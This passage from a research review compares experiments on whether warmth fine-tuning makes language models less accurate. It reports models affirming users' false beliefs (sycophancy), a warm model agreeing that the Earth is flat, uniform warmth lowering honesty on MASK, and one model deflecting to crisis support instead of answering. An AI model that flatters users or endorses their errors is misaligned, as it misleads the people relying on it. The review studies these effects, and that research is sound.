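In another version, the user suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France. The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The paper reports that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief. Agreeing with users whether or not they are right is called sycophancy.

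The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) estimates that warmth training raised errors by 7.6 points when the user stated no belief and by 11.0 points when the user stated a false one. Much of the 11-point increase would therefore have occurred without the false belief, which added only about 3.4 points.

The table gives the preprint's figures for how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost, averaged over the four tests.

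| Model | Question alone | With sadness | With a false belief | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Sadness greatly increased the loss of accuracy in three models but reduced it in Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. Llama-8B lost almost no accuracy when it was given only the question, so the plain versions of these four tests would have shown almost no problem with that model.

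Warmth may also make errors more harmful. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment in which people agreed more with a warm chatbot than with a neutral one when the chatbot's answer was wrong. Warmth did not change how often people checked answers, and few mentioned the chatbot's warmth when they explained their choices.

### What the Oxford controls show

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the tone of the data, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked for general damage with MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU, but no other score on either test changed by more than 3 points. Warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer who ran only these standard tests would have missed most of the loss in accuracy.

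Reply length explains little of the rise in errors. The warm models wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies contained more errors. But after adjusting for length, the researchers still found a rise of 7.0 points.

The most informative control was a cold version of the training data, with concise, emotionally neutral replies. Three models trained on it did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates ranging from 3 percentage points higher to 13 lower. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore does not necessarily reduce accuracy.

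The cold data also make it less likely that warmth training did harm because rewriting the replies to be warmer had introduced factual mistakes. According to the preprint, GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. The cold replies would probably have inherited any such mistakes, yet training on those replies did little harm.

The researchers excluded refusals from the scores on every test except Disinfo, which slightly complicates the comparison. In the preprint, Llama-70B refused medical questions 633 times before warmth training and 50 times afterwards, so the warm model was graded on questions that the original had refused. If those questions were unusually hard, some of the warm model's apparent loss of accuracy came from answering more of them.

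### The same conversations without a change of tone

Shi and colleagues rebuilt the Oxford dataset on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, to find out what would have happened if the replies had kept their original tone. They made three versions. The no-tone version kept ChatGPT's replies as they were. The warm version used the Oxford instructions for warmth. The adaptive version was direct for factual questions, firm with mistaken users, professional for medical or legal matters and warm for personal troubles.

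They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size on each version and ran eleven tests. The table gives results for six of the tests, averaged over the three models. CounselBench rates the empathy of replies to mental-health questions from 1 to 5, and MASK measures honesty under pressure.

| Test | Before training | No-tone | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 69.3% | 70.7% | 71.3% |
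| TriviaQA | 56.3% | 49.3% | 49.7% | 48.3% |
| MedQA | 64.3% | 59.3% | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| GSM8K | 68.0% | 54.7% | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| MASK | 49.7% | 46.3% | 54.7% | 70.0% |
| CounselBench | 3.66 | 3.16 | 4.26 | 3.28 |

On the first three tests, which measure factual knowledge, the models lost an average of 6.3 points after no-tone training and 5.9 after warm training. The loss after warm training is close to the Oxford average, but warmth may not explain it, because no-tone training lowered scores as much.

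Shi and colleagues attribute the damage to distribution shift, a mismatch between the training text and the test tasks. Unfamiliar safety data lowered reasoning models' mathematics scores in much the same way. The training conversations often run over many turns, whereas most of the tests use single questions. Training on these conversations could weaken skills that they rarely use.

Some effects of tone don't show up in the averages. On TriviaQA, Llama and Qwen each scored 4 points lower after warm training than after no-tone training, but DeepSeek scored 9 points higher.

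### Training data that match the tests

If mismatched data caused the problem, better-matched data should do less harm. Shi and colleagues built a second dataset of 4,803 examples from ten sources, chosen to match the abilities they tested. GPT-4o wrote one set of replies in a uniformly warm tone and another in a tone adapted to the task.

Training on the warm set lowered accuracy on the three knowledge tests by only 0.6 points on average. Some of the examples came from the training sections of the tests, including MedQA, so practice may have hidden some loss of accuracy. But practice cannot easily explain the results on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, since none of the warm set's ten sources came from either test. Llama and DeepSeek kept their scores on both, and Qwen lost only 2 and 3 points.

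This dataset lacked a no-tone version, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of warmth as the first one tried to. The dataset was also less than a third the size of the first, so less training may partly explain why the models were damaged less.

The results are good except on MASK, which tests honesty. Its 125 prompts press a model to state falsehoods, for example by asking for a persuasive article on why the moon landing was a hoax. The test compares what the model writes with the beliefs it expresses in reply to other prompts. The table shows the share of honest results with the matched data.

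| Model | Before training | Uniformly warm | Adaptive tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Uniform warmth lowered honesty in all three models, and they scored lower with it than with an adaptive tone. With 125 prompts, each score has a margin of error of up to about 9 points, so Qwen's drop could be chance. Llama's 23-point drop is much less likely to be chance. These results are evidence against the claim that better data remove all the harm from warmth.

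With the larger dataset, however, the warm-trained models were more honest on MASK than the no-tone models in all three cases, so the results don't show that a warm tone always reduces honesty. The adaptive replies may also have taught more than tone, since the firm ones gave the models examples of correcting a mistaken user.

### Emotional remarks in EMOFACT

Shi and colleagues also examined emotional messages, where the Oxford study found the largest losses. Their EMOFACT benchmark takes 1,664 questions from ten of the tests and adds a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each one. They ran it on Llama and DeepSeek, and on the versions of both that they had trained on matched data.

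Emotional remarks lowered accuracy on a medical reasoning test in five of the six models. Llama without warmth training fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering. The warm-trained Llama fell only from 53% to 49%. On trivia, emotional remarks lowered Llama's accuracy by 4 points without warmth training and 5 points with it, and DeepSeek's by 4 points without it and 1 point with it. Warmth training therefore did not consistently make the models more sensitive to emotion.

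This differs from the Oxford result for sadness but does not refute it. EMOFACT did not test the models trained on the larger conversation dataset, and Shi and colleagues did not combine emotional remarks with false beliefs about the factual questions.

### How warm did the models become?

The models trained on matched data may have kept their accuracy because they became little or no warmer, which seriously limits what the experiment can show about the effect of warmth. Their CounselBench scores changed by +0.14 for Llama, −0.39 for Qwen and +0.09 for DeepSeek, whereas warm training on the larger dataset had raised the scores by 0.81, 0.05 and 0.94, respectively.

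CounselBench covers only mental-health questions, so Shi and colleagues trained additional evaluators on texts with human ratings of empathy. With these evaluators and two general-purpose judge models, the warm-trained version scored highest in 17 of 18 comparisons, though many of the increases were small.

Shi and colleagues tested SocioT Warmth, the Oxford metric, on pairs of replies that people had rated for empathy. Its ranking matched the human ranking in 31% of cases, compared with about 80% for the best judge model. It did worst when a sympathetic reply was paired with a much shorter neutral one, and it usually scored the neutral one higher. In one set of examples, "Just OK." scored twice as high as a long and sympathetic reply. On pairs of similar length, the metric did no better than chance.

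The Oxford models' replies became shorter with training, so their warmth scores could be inflated if the metric gives short text higher scores. The human ratings are better evidence that the models became warmer. The error rates do not depend on the metric, but the metric cannot show how much accuracy the models lost for a given increase in warmth.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The cold and no-tone versions are different controls. In the Oxford experiment, GPT-4o rewrote both the warm and the cold replies, so both sets of models learned from its wording. But cold replies are concise and direct, which may suit factual questions. Llama-70B became 7 points more accurate on plain questions after cold training, so the gap between warm and cold models may reflect both harm from warmth and a benefit from directness.

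The no-tone control avoids that problem, but its replies are ChatGPT's original text, while the warm replies were rewritten. If rewriting made the text clearer or closer to the models' own style, this could have offset some of the harm from warmth. A version rewritten in a neutral tone would separate the effect of tone from the effect of rewriting, but neither team tested one.

Shi and colleagues also trained for longer and at twice the learning rate. They used almost ten times as many conversations as the Oxford team, although they made one pass through the data instead of two. Fine-tuning could have done little general damage to the Oxford models and much more to theirs. If so, both teams could be right about their own experiments.

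The answer format also matters. The Oxford experiment found accuracy losses in free-text replies but mostly not on MMLU, which is multiple-choice. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, which might miss errors that appear only when a model talks to a user. Both experiments used free-text answers for TriviaQA, but Shi and colleagues required an exact match to the reference, so a correct but chatty answer could be marked wrong.

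Shi and colleagues' mathematics scores are especially hard to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B scored 39% on GSM8K before training, but the same model scored 77.1% in the Oxford preprint. The Oxford prompt called for step-by-step reasoning, while Shi and colleagues asked for only a number in JSON. When they added the Oxford instructions for warmth to their prompt, the score rose from 39% to 65%. They think the detailed instructions helped the model organize its reasoning. The fall from 39% to 25% after no-tone training may likewise reflect a change in how the model answers rather than in how well it can calculate.

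The Oxford experiment gives good evidence that one kind of warmth training reduced accuracy, and that training a colder style on the same conversations did not. Shi and colleagues show that training on such conversations can do similar damage without added warmth. Their evidence does not establish their stronger claim that warmth is not the root cause, since uniform warmth did worse than adaptive tone on MASK.

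### Are a model's warm answers less often correct?

Neither experiment measured the accuracy of the ideal constrained distribution g. Let the rule b accept an answer if its warmth exceeds some threshold. For a given question, g then consists of the answers the untouched model would have given warmly anyway, in their original proportions. Its accuracy is

(accuracy of the base model) × (share of correct answers that are warm) / Z,

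where Z is the share of all answers that are warm.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and 10% of its correct answers and 15% of its wrong ones are warm. Then Z, the share of all answers that are warm, is 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11, and g is right 0.08/0.11 = 73% of the time. This is a drop of about 7 points, close to the Oxford average, so a fairly weak association between warmth and error would be enough to explain the whole effect. If correct and wrong answers were equally likely to be warm, g would be as accurate as the base model.

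The loss after training splits into two parts:

(base accuracy − accuracy of g) + (accuracy of g − trained model's accuracy).

The first part of the accuracy loss comes from the rule and counts toward the intrinsic distortion. It is large if warm text is itself less often correct. The second part comes from training and counts toward the approximation error, and it is large if the tuning data cause the loss.

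Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a reason to expect the first. People often soften hard truths or tell white lies to protect a relationship, so the human text that models learn from may associate warmth with accommodating falsehoods. Some evidence supports this link. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire tested on 877 people, found that ratings of a model's sycophancy and empathy consistently rose together. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), adjusting a model's internal activity to reduce sycophancy also made it less warm, even after the researchers removed the overlap between the two adjustments.

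A model might be able to learn to be kind to users without also learning to agree with their mistakes. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that researchers could separately adjust a model's agreement with false claims, its agreement with true ones and its praise of the user.

### Warmth by prompt alone

Asking for warmth in the prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so damage from fine-tuning cannot explain any loss of accuracy. In the preprint, Ibrahim and colleagues prompted two models for warmth without fine-tuning them for it. On plain questions, Llama-70B became 4.4 points more accurate and Qwen-32B became 4.1 points less accurate. When the user also stated a false belief, Qwen-32B lost 9.3 points, while Llama-70B barely changed. In the published paper, they add GPT-4o and conclude that prompting causes similar losses, but smaller and less consistent ones than fine-tuning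 does.

Shi and colleagues found a larger effect in Llama-3.1-8B. With the same Oxford instructions, its score fell from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA and from 55% to 43% on MedQA. These losses occurred without fine-tuning, so distribution shift in fine-tuning cannot explain them.

Warmth alone does not explain them either. Another prompt, with an instruction to make emotional connection the highest priority, produced almost the same empathy score as the Oxford prompt (4.69 compared with 4.67). The model's accuracy still differed by about 10 points, at 68% on TruthfulQA and 52% on MedQA. The Oxford prompt also includes an instruction to use the casual style of a close friend, which may have caused the difference.

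A third prompt, which put accuracy first and warmth second, raised TruthfulQA accuracy to 80% and made the replies slightly more empathetic than the plain prompt did. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) also found that instructing one system to adopt different personalities changed how complete its answers to factual questions were, but not whether they were correct. The questions may have been too easy to reveal a loss of accuracy, since one was about the Great Wall of China.

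Prompting is still an imperfect substitute for sampling from g. In the GUARD experiments, a prompt changed much more about the text than the rule required. A warm prompt could do the same, for example by making the model predict a less careful conversation.

### A test that could decide

Researchers could use rejection sampling to keep only the warm answers from a model that hasn't been trained for warmth, then compare their accuracy with that of all the model's answers. No published study seems to have done this.

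Each question should count equally in the average, however many warm answers it produces. Otherwise, questions that tend to get friendly replies would count more, and they may be easier or harder than the rest. The warmth threshold should match the tone of the trained model the researchers want to explain.

The warmth rating must also not reward agreement. If a judge model rates "You're right" as warm and a gentle correction as cold, the filter will select wrong answers whenever the user is mistaken. That would be a fault in b and would not show that warmth and accuracy conflict. Raters could score an answer's tone toward the user separately from whether it endorses the user's claim.

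The number of draws needed depends on how often the untouched model is warm. The Oxford tests had 1,625 questions. If 11% of draws were accepted, collecting 20 warm answers to each question would take about 295,000 draws, fewer than the 440,000 answers that Ibrahim and colleagues analyzed. If only one in a thousand were accepted, it would take 32.5 million. In that case, researchers could start with messages from sad users, which probably draw warm replies more often and produced the largest average loss of accuracy in the Oxford experiment.

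If the kept answers were as accurate as the rest, training would have caused the whole loss. If they were 7 points less accurate, the rule could account for a loss as large as the one the Oxford team found. A smaller gap would mean that the rule and training each caused part of the loss. Fine-tuning the same model on the kept answers would then show how much of the remaining loss a developer could avoid by using data in the model's own words.

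Even if the intrinsic loss of accuracy were large, a system could still give warm and accurate answers by working out the answer first and adding the friendly wording afterwards, much as it can reason in free text before converting the result to JSON. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

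### Politeness is a different rule

Results for warmth may not carry over to a rule that requires only politeness, because a reply can be polite without being warm. In the Oxford paper's example, a sad user suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model replies that there may be a misunderstanding and corrects the claim, which is cool but polite enough to satisfy such a rule. The warm model expresses sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

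Most experiments on politeness and accuracy vary the user's tone instead of constraining the model's, and their results conflict. In *Mind Your Tone* (2025), GPT-4o answered 50 questions slightly less accurately when the prompt was polite than when it was rude. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) mostly found the reverse for three other models. Very rude prompts scored lower in 27 of 36 comparisons, though none of the differences for Gemini were significant. *No Universal Courtesy* (Kumar, 2026) found that polite prompts improved the quality of replies by up to 11%, depending on the language and the model.

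Research on polite replies has mostly focused on things other than accuracy. For example, *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) looks at how people and models word an opinion of someone's performance when they want to be informative, kind or both. It can also be difficult to tell which replies are polite. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which a standard metric rated 84.5% of a model's replies as polite, but only 41.7% were right for the culture in question.

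No experiment seems to have trained a model to be polite without also making it warm and then measured its accuracy. Rejection sampling could supply this comparison with little extra work. Because it filters only finished answers, researchers could draw one set of answers from an unmodified model and select from it once for warmth and once for politeness.
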